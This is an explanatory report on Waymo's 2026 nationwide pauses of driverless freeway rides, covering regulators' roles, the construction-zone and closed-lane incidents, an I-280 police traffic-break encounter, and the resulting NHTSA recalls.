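# Waymo's nationwide pause of freeway rides, November 2026

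## Waymo's freeway service and who regulates it

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driverless taxis that riders hail through an app. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred these cars from the state's freeways. The ban came after some of them drove through construction zones, according to the CBS News article *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every US market that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was its second suspension of freeway rides that year; the first began in May. The cars kept running on surface streets (ordinary city and suburban roads).

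### The size of the service

Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). Ten months earlier, CBT News's city-by-city figures added up to 2,500. The most recent ride count is from May 2026, when the company was giving about 500,000 rides a week and wanted to reach 1 million, as thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) reported.

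Waymo's cars use an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, that the company calls the Waymo Driver. Of the two generations now on the road, the fifth drives Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace cars and the sixth drives the Ojai, a small van built on a platform from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

Sources differ on how many markets Waymo serves. Quartz (2026) listed eleven cities in July 2026: four in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio), two in California (San Francisco and Los Angeles), two in Florida (Miami and Orlando), and Phoenix, Nashville and Atlanta. It named four more where driverless cars were about to start. Three of the four opened to the public at the beginning of September, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, according to Chen's *Waymo's robotaxis are now available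 in Las Vegas* (2026). That brought the total to 15, the number of metro areas Potter gives in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto's CNN report, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), cites the company for a lower figure of 13 operating areas, with freeway driving in five of them.

It is unclear why the two counts differ. San Antonio does not explain the difference. Waymo had stopped service there earlier in the year but opened the city to all riders on 14 October, as it announced that day in *From the road* (2026). *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that riders in those two cities will book through Uber until Waymo brings its own app there in January 2028. Leaving both cities out would give 13, but Austin is one of the five freeway areas on the company's own list.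 An "operating area" may include two neighbouring cities that other outlets count separately, but this is a guess.

On either count, only about a third of Waymo's markets had freeway rides, but these were mostly the large ones. Of the 2,500 cars in the CBT News figures from November 2025, 1,000 were in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 200 in Austin, which left 100 for Atlanta. The newer cities have since changed those proportions by an uncertain amount.

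### How freeway rides began and spread

In a driverless freeway ride, the car enters, follows and leaves a freeway with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo introduces these rides in stages. First, a trained specialist sits in the driver's seat while the system drives. Then the seat is empty and the only passengers are employees and their guests, before Waymo opens the rides to paying riders. In August 2026, Waymo announced that driverless tests would soon begin on Dallas freeways, describing them in that month's *From the road* (2026) as "the final step before offering these routes to public riders."

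Waymo began carrying paying riders on freeways in November 2025, announcing the service on the 12th. Until then it had kept its robotaxis on urban and suburban roads, according to *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (Axios, 12 November 2025). At first, only some customers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix had access. Employees and guests had already been riding on freeways for more than a year. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called driverless freeway operation "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master" in a statement quoted in KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

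As part of the preparation, engineers simulated traffic scenes and varied the behaviour of the Waymo car, the actions of other road users and the surroundings, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo also worked out protocols for freeway driving with the California Highway Patrol. Customers could set a preference for freeways in the app without booking a special kind of trip, and the car would take a freeway if it was substantially faster.

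Waymo's launch statement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), named Austin and Atlanta as the next cities for freeway service, but Miami got it first. On 15 April 2026 the company opened its Miami service to everyone and added highways, including Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways. The local television station WSVN reported that riders could ask for early highway access in the app.

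Waymo began public freeway rides in Austin sometime between the end of April and mid-November 2026. At the end of April, it was still testing on the city's freeways with specialists at the wheel, and it declined to give Axios a timeline (*What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026). By November, the company listed Austin among its freeway markets, but still not Atlanta.

### Why freeways matter to the business

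Freeways matter to Waymo largely because they shorten trips. Butler (2026), writing in the *Miami Herald*, described a Waymo ride in March from an office park near Miami International Airport to Brickell, the city's financial district. The trip normally takes about 25 minutes, but it took nearly an hour on city streets. Few people will choose such a ride when a human driver can take the expressway. The slow trip also ties up the car for more than twice as long, which may matter just as much to a company that wants to double its weekly rides. At the launch, Waymo estimated that freeways could cut ride times by up to half, which fits the Miami example.

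Airports account for much of the demand. Waymo called them "a top destination" in its *2025 year in review* (2025), pointing to its years of service at Phoenix Sky Harbor. It had also just obtained permits for the San Jose and San Francisco airports. Airports are usually at the edge of a city, next to a freeway, and riders going there need to arrive in time for their flights.

Freeways also make it practical to serve a whole metropolitan region as one area. On the day freeway rides began, Waymo combined its San Francisco territory with San Jose, about 50 miles south, into a single 260-square-mile zone. A car can make that trip on surface streets, but so slowly that few riders would want it. For Los Angeles, Waymo gave the example of a ride from Downtown to Culver City.

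### Who decides where the cars may drive

US states decide whether and on what terms driverless cars may use their roads, while the federal government deals with defects in the vehicles. California divides its share of the work between two agencies, as the California Public Utilities Commission explains in its August decision, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

The DMV decides whether automated cars may operate on public roads. A manufacturer's application for a deployment permit must specify the "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which the cars are meant to drive. The DMV issues the permit if it finds that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. To enter a new area, a manufacturer must amend its application and wait for approval.

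The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the carrying of paying passengers. It asks for proof of the DMV permit and of insurance, together with a Passenger Safety Plan. In the plan the company explains, for example, how a passenger can reach its staff during a ride and what it will do if someone outside the car turns hostile. The commission does not repeat the DMV's assessment of the driving. Waymo has been through the double procedure four times:

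| What Waymo wanted to open to paying riders | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| Further parts of the Peninsula, including San Jose | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai van | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

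According to the CPUC, its staff accepted Waymo's revised safety plan in March 2024 for an area that the DMV had already approved in January. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes the March decision more broadly, as the CPUC approving Waymo for freeway driving, which could confuse the two agencies' roles.

A dispute over the most recent application shows how the DMV and the CPUC divide responsibility. San Diego's public transport authority objected that stalled Waymo cars could block streets or trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. It also complained that local governments have no say over where the cars operate. CPUC staff replied that safe driving on public roads is the DMV's responsibility, and that the question of local control belongs in the commission's separate proceeding on rules for automated vehicles. A city can therefore petition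 the state but cannot order robotaxis off its streets, and an order to leave the freeways on safety grounds was always likely to come from the DMV.

Potter points out that that agency's authority ends at the state line. The other three states with Waymo freeway rides have their own arrangements.

- **Arizona:** before driverless operation begins, a company must file with the state's Department of Transportation a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars meet the legal requirements.
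- **Florida:** state law allows driverless cars without a special operating permit and prevents cities from adding their own rules, and the Miami Herald wrote in January 2026 that no government agency routinely regulates Waymo's service.
- **Texas:** a 2025 law gives the state's own Department of Motor Vehicles the power to authorise commercial driverless service, and Waymo told Axios in April 2026 that it was in contact with that department.

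In Nevada, where Waymo has no freeway rides, the state's transport authority limits the number of cars companies may run. For the twelve months from September 2026, Waymo may run up to 1,000 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, out of a total of 8,000 for all companies, 蕃新聞 reported.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the only regulator with authority across all of Waymo's US markets. It oversees safety defects, but does not license taxi services or approve routes. It usually addresses defects through recalls, in which a manufacturer files a formal notice describing the defect and its remedy. For Waymo, a recall means changing the software or where the cars drive, rather than sending cars to a workshop. In June 2026, for example, the company filed a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis over incidents in construction zones and kept them off highways until new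 software was ready, as Curry (2026) described in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

### Why a temporary closure is hard for an automated driver

Freeways are in some ways simpler than city streets because they have no crossings and few pedestrians or cyclists. A Cornell University professor made this point in the San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time*, but added that higher speed makes any mistake more dangerous and requires the system to predict events further ahead.

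Waymo's cars combine sensor data with a detailed map of lanes, ramps and markings that the company prepares in advance. The map usually matches the road. When a crew closes a lane for the night, the map and the painted lines still show it as open, but the car has to follow the cones instead. Crews place cones far enough apart for a car to fit between them. Human drivers treat the row as a barrier, and the software has to recognize it as one from the separate cones, often in the dark and with work lights shining into the cameras.

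When a sign announces that a ramp is closed, the system must recognise the closure and, if its planned route uses that ramp, find another route before the car reaches it. The software update that preceded the return of freeway rides in July 2026 changed both how the system recognises scenes and how it plans routes around construction zones, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

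At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, so if the system identifies cones at 300 feet, the car has only roughly three seconds before it reaches them. On a city street, a car that cannot interpret a scene can usually slow down or stop without great danger, but stopping in a freeway lane risks a rear-end collision. A system that detects closures where there are none is therefore also unsafe.

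Police can close a road without using cones or signs. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave or drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, for instance while someone clears debris further on. Drivers can normally speed up and pass when the lane ahead is empty, but during a traffic break they must stay behind the patrol car even though the lanes beyond it are empty. The only indication may be the patrol car's movement and flashing lights.

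## The first pause, May to July 2026

Waymo first suspended freeway rides after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes or sections 13 times. The fullest account of these incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which NHTSA published but Waymo wrote, as manufacturers do for all such reports. In the 17 June version, Waymo only promised a remedy. The updated version, submitted on 2 July, describes the finished remedy and when the cars received it. Both versions describe the same events and defect.

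### Phoenix and the Bay Area

The first six cases happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs announcing ramp closures and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal body that reviews events and can restrict driving, began meeting about all six cases.

Waymo opened highway rides in Miami between the two Phoenix dates, as WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026) reported. The filing's chronology starts with the committee's meetings, so it is unclear whether anyone at Waymo knew of the 11 April case when the Miami rides began.

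The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. Waymo did not specify in the filing where the restriction applied, but Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, places it in Phoenix. The restriction had probably ended by mid-May, because Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*, lists Phoenix among the four markets that had freeway trips before the wider pause.

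On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area left open freeway lanes and drove between cones into adjacent lanes closed for construction. Better information about closed ramps would not have kept them out, since they were already on the freeway.

Twelve of the 13 cases fell on two days. One likely reason is that the cars share the same software. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver usually gets it right, but robotaxis are likely to keep making the same mistake until someone at the company notices and keeps the fleet away. The filing contains no road names or times of day, however, so it doesn't show whether the seven Bay Area cars passed through the same row of cones.

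### A passenger's account

San Francisco resident Elliot Slade says he and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. The Washington Times (2026) treated the ride as one of the seven Bay Area cases. The filing has no details of individual rides that could confirm this.

Slade told Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that the car reached the zone about five minutes into the trip. It first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo." The Waymo eventually left the zone, took an exit and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

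Slade told the television station KPIX that the car had been going 70 mph and that "no one was picking up." After the car stopped, a Waymo representative called and the couple got out. The Washington Times reported that the company offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each.

Waymo's filing supports part of this account. Waymo reported that cars drove between cones and that the defect could make them travel "at speed" inside a construction zone. The evidence for the 70 mph speed and the police chase is Slade's word and a video. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes the video as mostly audio, and Slade says sirens can be heard in it.

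SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator at Waymo taking over the car before the trouble began. If the report is right, a person at Waymo was involved before the car went through the cones. Slade's complaint that nobody answered could still be true, because the operator may have been dealing with the car without speaking to the passengers.

### How a car can end up between the cones

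Waymo described the defect as the system failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards," or both. The company did not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars each explanation applied to. It also left the field for the defect's cause empty in both versions of the form.

A car can enter a zone because its software has not recognised it, or because the software has ranked the hazards wrongly. Driving software commonly compares several possible paths, adds up penalties for the dangers and rule violations on each, and selects the path with the lowest total.

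Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 60 mph when a truck on its left starts to move into its lane. The lane on its right is empty, but cones mark it as closed. The robotaxi can brake hard, which risks a collision from behind, or steer right between the cones. The penalties here are invented:

| | Brake and stay in the open lane | Steer between the cones |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from other traffic | 6 | 1 |
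| Total if entering a closed lane adds 20 | 6 | 21 |
| Total if entering a closed lane adds only 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Total if the system does not recognise the closure | 6 | 1 |

The car brakes if the penalty for entering the closed lane is 20, but if the penalty is 3, it steers between the cones even though the system has correctly identified them. Waymo gave no such figures in the filing, and its real software must choose among far more than two options, but better cameras or a better map would not fix this kind of error.

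The example may also help explain why a car would speed up afterwards. The closed lane is empty, at least for some distance, so the car would drive at freeway speed unless its software slowed it down for the construction zone. That is more dangerous for the crew working further along than the original swerve.

### The pause becomes public

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area cases, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. According to the filing, the committee considered "these and other events." The other events may be only the six in Phoenix, but they could also include cases that Waymo did not list.

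Riders found out two days later, on Thursday 21 May, when they saw in the app that the freeway routes had gone, Hawkins reported. Waymo then confirmed the pause. Waymo's *Announcements*, a help page with news for riders, lists new airports and cabin settings but not the pause.

Waymo said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume the routes soon, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It said service on surface streets would continue. In a longer statement to Reuters, which Newswav reposted, Waymo described the pause as one of its "proactive decisions" and thanked riders for their patience.

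Hawkins noted that a Waymo spokesperson named construction zones as the concern but did not explain what had gone wrong in them. Waymo cited no specific incident, although seven of its cars had entered closed lanes three days earlier. News outlets pointed to Slade's video instead.

Waymo also said that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, that would come to 380,000 times, or roughly one closed-lane entry for every 29,000 times a car navigated a zone. This probably understates the problem, because all 13 entries happened on freeways, while Waymo did not limit its figure to freeways and its cars also pass roadworks on city streets. The freeway rate would then be higher, but calculating it would require knowing how many of the 10,000 were on freeways.

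### The recall of 3,871 vehicles

Waymo's Safety Board, the internal body that decides on recalls, reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. On 8 June, it decided on a recall. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), is dated 17 June and gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report. It lists the restriction on freeway driving as an interim measure, with the remedy still under development.

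The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation automated driving system. Waymo excluded cars that could not drive on freeways without a human driver, and estimated that all the recalled vehicles ran the affected software and had the defect. The filing contains only 13 entries. Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it had no customers to notify.

The construction-zone recall was Waymo's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The previous one was over cars driving into flooded roads. Parks counted six recalls of Waymo's robotaxis in all, including one in December over their behaviour around stopped school buses.

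When the recall became public, Waymo said it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones (Quartz, 2026). The company told CNBC that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and "proactively notified state and federal regulators," according to The Washington Times. KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported instead that regulators identified the problem and the pause followed.

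Waymo's version fits the documents better. NHTSA's letter acknowledges a notification from the company, and the chronology shows that Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May. But Waymo wrote that chronology, and it contains nothing about conversations with regulators before the recall. In May, the company did not volunteer how many cars were involved or what they had done. The public learned this in mid-June, about four weeks after the pause became known.

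### What Waymo changed

In the June version of the filing, Waymo promised software to help its cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were in one, along with "additional operational protocols." The July version is more specific.

Waymo improved its software's recognition of freeway construction zones and changed how the software ranks them against other hazards. These changes address the two failures in the description of the defect. In the truck example, the new ranking would mean a higher penalty for entering the closed lane. But if the penalty were too high, the car might hit a vehicle that had stopped in front of it rather than cross a row of cones into an empty lane. Waymo wrote that the update would "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones, but did not explain how it had balanced these risks.

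The software also reduces speed when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if it recognizes the zone late. A car traveling at 35 mph needs only about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 70 mph. However, a false alarm will also slow the car on an open freeway.

Another change improved how the cars respond to authorised emergency vehicles, though Waymo described this improvement only for cars that may be in a construction zone. Waymo mentioned no police cars in its account of the 13 events. The change would make sense if at least one of the cars had failed to respond properly to a patrol car, as Slade says his did, but Waymo may have had other reasons for it.

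Waymo also made operational changes that improved how it identifies planned construction zones and keeps cars from entering them. This matters most for cases like those in Phoenix, where the closures had been scheduled before the cars set out. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns that transport agencies feed information about highway construction into data exchanges that connect to vehicles. Waymo did not disclose in the filing whether it uses these exchanges.

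The June changes probably extended Waymo's existing practice of routing cars around roadworks. Around the time freeway rides began, Waymo warned Bay Area riders on its announcements page that a construction project on Highway 101 might send more trips onto Interstate 280.

The last part of the remedy is more "Remote Assistance capability," meaning more help from remote Waymo staff once a car has entered a construction zone. Waymo did not explain what these staff can now do that they could not do before. They help only after the other safeguards have failed, and at freeway speed they may have little time to do so. Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, even with all these changes in place.

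### When the cars and the riders came back

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, according to the NHTSA filing of 2 July. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. But Waymo did not announce "Freeways are back!" until 29 July, as quoted in Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

Waymo most likely resumed driving on freeways before it resumed carrying the public on them, which would explain the gap of nearly five weeks. The filing concerns freeway operations, which can take place without paying passengers, while the July announcement was about rides. Waymo may have repeated some of the stages it went through when it first introduced freeway rides, but it did not disclose who was in the cars in June and July.

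A few customers may also have gotten freeway rides in that period. But Waymo's post described the return of freeway routes as "starting today," and KFBK News Radio quoted company spokesperson Sandy Karp as saying Waymo was "welcoming riders on freeways again." The restriction on freeway driving began to lift 37 days after 19 May, while riders had to wait at least 71 days.

Freeway rides resumed only in Phoenix on 29 July. Waymo said on its support page that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon," Engadget reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that rides would resume in San Francisco and Los Angeles in a matter of days, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. KFBK News Radio reported on 30 July that Waymo was resuming rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but Barmann wrote the same day that they had yet to resume in the Bay Area.

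The exact dates when freeway rides returned to those three markets are unclear, and Waymo's announcements page has no entry for the return. All three had freeway rides again by 11 November, when Waymo suspended them for the second time. Austin was not on the list in May or July, so its public freeway rides probably began after the first pause, between the end of July and 11 November.

Waymo told TechCrunch that freeway operations would resume "across its entire service area, including areas with construction," Gizmodo reported. Waymo did not announce any restriction to particular kinds of trip, such as airport rides, but riders without freeway access had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval.

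Even riders with access were not guaranteed a freeway trip. Waymo's help page *Freeway routes* says Waymo may route a car off part of a freeway for reasons known in advance, such as heavy traffic, or during the ride if conditions change. Engadget suggested that construction zones might be among those reasons. That would fit the changes Waymo had made for planned closures, and it would mean some trips still avoided the freeway after the pause had officially ended.

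## Closed lanes and a police traffic break, October and November 2026

Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway lanes again about two months after freeway rides returned. Waymo reported eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company listed them in recall report 26E086, which it filed with NHTSA on 19 November.

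The DMV named only two incidents when it explained its ban. In one, three cars drove into a construction zone. In the other, a car tried to get past a police traffic break. The two accounts overlap, and the dates are easy to mix up because so much happened on 6 November.

| Date | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Waymo |
| 5 November | Three cars drive into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame | DMV |
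| 6 November | A car tries to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 | DMV |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes | Waymo |
| 6 November | Waymo completes a separate update on responding to police at intersections | Waymo |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones | Waymo |
| 11 November | The DMV bars the cars from California freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere | DMV and Waymo |
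| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls | Waymo |

### Three cars near Burlingame

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman gave the date of the 5 November incident and the number of cars involved in a statement reported in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Barmann's *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (2026) places it on Highway 101 in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed the highway, telling the Associated Press that the recent "construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" had involved no injuries or collisions.

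Barmann seems to have merged this incident with an earlier one. He writes that the construction zone video apparently involved three Waymo cars, but the only construction zone video he describes is one a passenger posted in May. That ride was also on Highway 101, and Waymo counted seven cars in the Bay Area entries of 18 May. Groveman called the May events "similar incidents."

It is unclear whether the three cars entered the zone together. Groveman spoke of a single incident, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says they entered "on separate occasions." Waymo's staff could hardly have stopped the second and third cars if they followed within a minute or so, but if the cars were hours apart, the company had time to steer the rest of the fleet away from the closure and failed to. The DMV is the better source, since The Machine Record is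 a small site that summarises other reports, but what the DMV calls a single incident could still have lasted a whole night.

Waymo's summer changes were supposed to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them. Road crews usually schedule freeway closures in advance, so the changes probably should have kept Waymo's cars out of the Burlingame closure.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

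The next day, a Friday, a driverless Waymo met a traffic break on the northbound side of Interstate 280. Someone in the first row of held-up vehicles filmed what happened. The fullest description is by Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, and other accounts add details:

1. California Highway Patrol cars were holding traffic back near John Daly Boulevard while officers cleared debris from the road.
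2. The Waymo came up to the waiting vehicles. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes it as speeding past traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car.
3. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then hesitated. At one point its turn signal came on.
4. A patrol car swerved into the opening. Rivers adds that the Waymo drove onto the shoulder briefly before police blocked that way too.
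5. The Waymo gave up and settled back into the lane with everyone else.

The accounts differ on how fast the car was moving. Barmann describes it "blasting past" two patrol cars in the fast lane and then quickly trying to get around one that swerved, while Potter describes it creeping towards the gap. They could both be partly right if the car approached quickly and slowed near the patrol cars, but Potter's version fits better with the statement from the Highway Patrol, which emphasised that the car ultimately stayed behind the traffic break.

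They also differ on the date. The television station ABC7 shared the video on Tuesday 10 November, and Maxwell took that to be the day of the incident. Barmann placed the incident "early last week," which would also be after the weekend. The DMV's date of 6 November is more reliable, and the video took a few days to spread. It had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.

The turn signal suggests that the software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic with a gap beside them, though this is only an outsider's guess. Driving software normally overtakes a slow vehicle when there is room beside it, and signals before changing lanes. In this case it would approach, signal, move towards the gap and stop when the gap closed, which is roughly what the car did.

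Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognises the police only when their lights are flashing. The question implies the lights were off, though he doesn't say so. A patrol car moving from lane to lane without lights would be a harder case for the software, but most human drivers would still stay behind it.

Over the summer, Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, but this may not have helped. A crew clearing debris behind a few patrol cars doesn't look much like a construction zone, and there may have been no cones or warning signs for the system to detect.

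The Highway Patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo, and that the agency had no contact with the company about the incident before or afterwards, Potter reported. Since 1 July, California has required robotaxi companies to staff an emergency line that connects first responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds, according to Maxwell. That is slow for a situation like this one, because a car travelling at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile in that time. An officer can close a gap sooner by driving into it, but this puts the officer in the path of a car whose next move is hard to predict.

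It is unclear whether anyone was riding in the Waymo or whether one of the company's remote operators was watching. Potter found no report of a citation.

### The events in the recall report

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes recall report 26E086. After eight events, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes." On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction."

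"Reduce exposure" suggests that the update was meant to make the cars encounter fewer closed lanes, for instance by routing them around known closures, and not to make them better at recognising cones. Such a change works only for closures that Waymo knows about, and the three cars may have met one it didn't. They also may not have had the update yet. In June, Waymo needed 13 days to update all its driverless cars, and this time only three days had passed.

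The Burlingame entries fall within the period of the first eight events. If Waymo counted each car as one event, Burlingame accounts for three of the eight, leaving five that the DMV did not name. If it counted the three cars as a single event, seven are left. The traffic break may also be one of the eight, since the period ends on the day it happened.

The DMV says three cars entered closed lanes on 5 November, and Waymo says three did so on 9 November. These were probably two separate groups, though they could be the same three cars. If they were the same, either the DMV or Waymo got the date wrong by four days for an event that both had just examined. Waymo also says its three entries happened after the software update, while the DMV's date is the day before the update.

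### Did any of them happen outside California?

Burlingame, California, is the only known location for a closed-lane entry in this period. The other events could have happened in any of the five markets with freeway rides.

The evidence on whether the entries of 9 November happened in California is weak and mixed. If they did, they would have strengthened the DMV's case by showing that cars still entered closed lanes after Waymo had changed the software, yet Groveman did not mention them in the statement that ABC News carried on 17 November. This suggests that they happened in another state. But the Waymo spokesperson referred to "encounters" on US 101, which could cover more than one night, including that of 9 November.

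Waymo paused freeway rides in every market and recalled cars nationwide, but those decisions don't show whether any car outside the Bay Area entered a closed lane. Cars in Phoenix or Miami would have the same defect as those in the Bay Area if they ran the same software, even if none had entered a closed lane.

### Comparison with the spring

The autumn list contains 11 events in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring, so events were only slightly less frequent after the June recall than before it. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added Austin to its freeway markets, so the number of entries per freeway mile may have fallen further, but we can't tell without the freeway mileage for each period.

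Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, 98 days before the first date on the new list. The gap may mean that the summer remedy worked until something changed, such as the software, the kind of roadworks or the hours of darkness. Alternatively, the cars may have driven few freeway miles over the summer, as Waymo brought riders back in stages. There may also have been earlier entries that Waymo did not count as part of this defect.

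The events were again clustered, though perhaps less than in the spring, when 12 of 13 fell on two days. If Waymo counted each car as a separate event, at least six of the 11 autumn events happened on 5 and 9 November.

### Is it the same defect as in June?

In the June filing to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that its cars could "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" because they failed to recognise the zone or ranked the hazards wrongly. In November, Waymo described the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits this wording to the DMV, but links it to the recall report.

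Waymo said in a public statement that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

The November description is broader because it refers to closed lanes, and lanes can close for crashes, debris and police operations as well as construction. Waymo may have chosen the term because some of the October events did not involve construction, or to avoid having to file a third recall if cars entered lanes closed for another reason.

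Both descriptions include a failure to recognise the closure. The November wording does not mention the ranking of hazards, perhaps because Waymo believes its summer software corrected that ranking. But "failing to avoid" could still cover a car that recognises a closed lane and enters it anyway to get away from a truck.

The words "at speed" are also missing from the November wording. The summer software may have slowed the cars in the autumn, but only if they detected the construction zone. Waymo's public statement gives no speeds.

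This looks like the same failure, described more broadly. The June wording would have covered the three entries of 9 November, in which cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. It is less certain that the software cause is the same. A car can enter a coned-off lane because it doesn't detect the cones, because it detects them but doesn't treat them as a barrier, or because its map overrides what it detects, and each of these needs a different repair.

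Waymo filed a new recall even though the failure was very similar to the one it had tried to fix in June. It had told NHTSA that all its driverless cars had the earlier remedy by June 29, so the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn were presumably already running software meant to keep them out.

### How many vehicles the recall covers

The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, Rivers reported. That is 617, or 16 percent, more than in June, when the recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles. The number of sixth-generation vehicles may not be 617, because Waymo may have added or retired older cars since June.

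At least one early report gave the number as 3,871, according to The Machine Record. The June recall covered the same number of vehicles, so the reporter probably took the figure from the older filing.

The addition of the sixth generation matters more than the larger total. Wilkins writes that the first eight events involved both generations. If so, the newer system has not solved the problem, and the fault is probably in software the two generations share. But Wilkins may have been describing which vehicles the recall covers, in which case all eight events could have involved older cars.

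Waymo says it knows of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, Claims Journal reported, and the DMV's statement does not contradict this. The danger is mainly to road workers, who may be on foot in a lane they believe is closed. Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that this danger is small. Waymo told NHTSA in June that driving at speed in a construction zone makes collisions more likely.

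### The recall over manual traffic control

The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. The article gives no date or place for the collision and does not mention whether anyone was hurt. Waymo's statement that there were no collisions or injuries applies only to the closed-lane recall.

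Rivers's article describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Suppose a car stops for an officer's raised hand, and then a bus passes between them and blocks the car's view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the order still applied. Software that uses only what the sensors detect at that moment might follow the green light, as if nobody were directing traffic. To avoid this, the system has to store the instruction until the officer changes it or leaves. Waymo's account fits this explanation but is less detailed.

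Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed that recall. Rivers believes each recall covers the entire fleet, which makes sense for the intersection problem because every robotaxi drives on surface streets.

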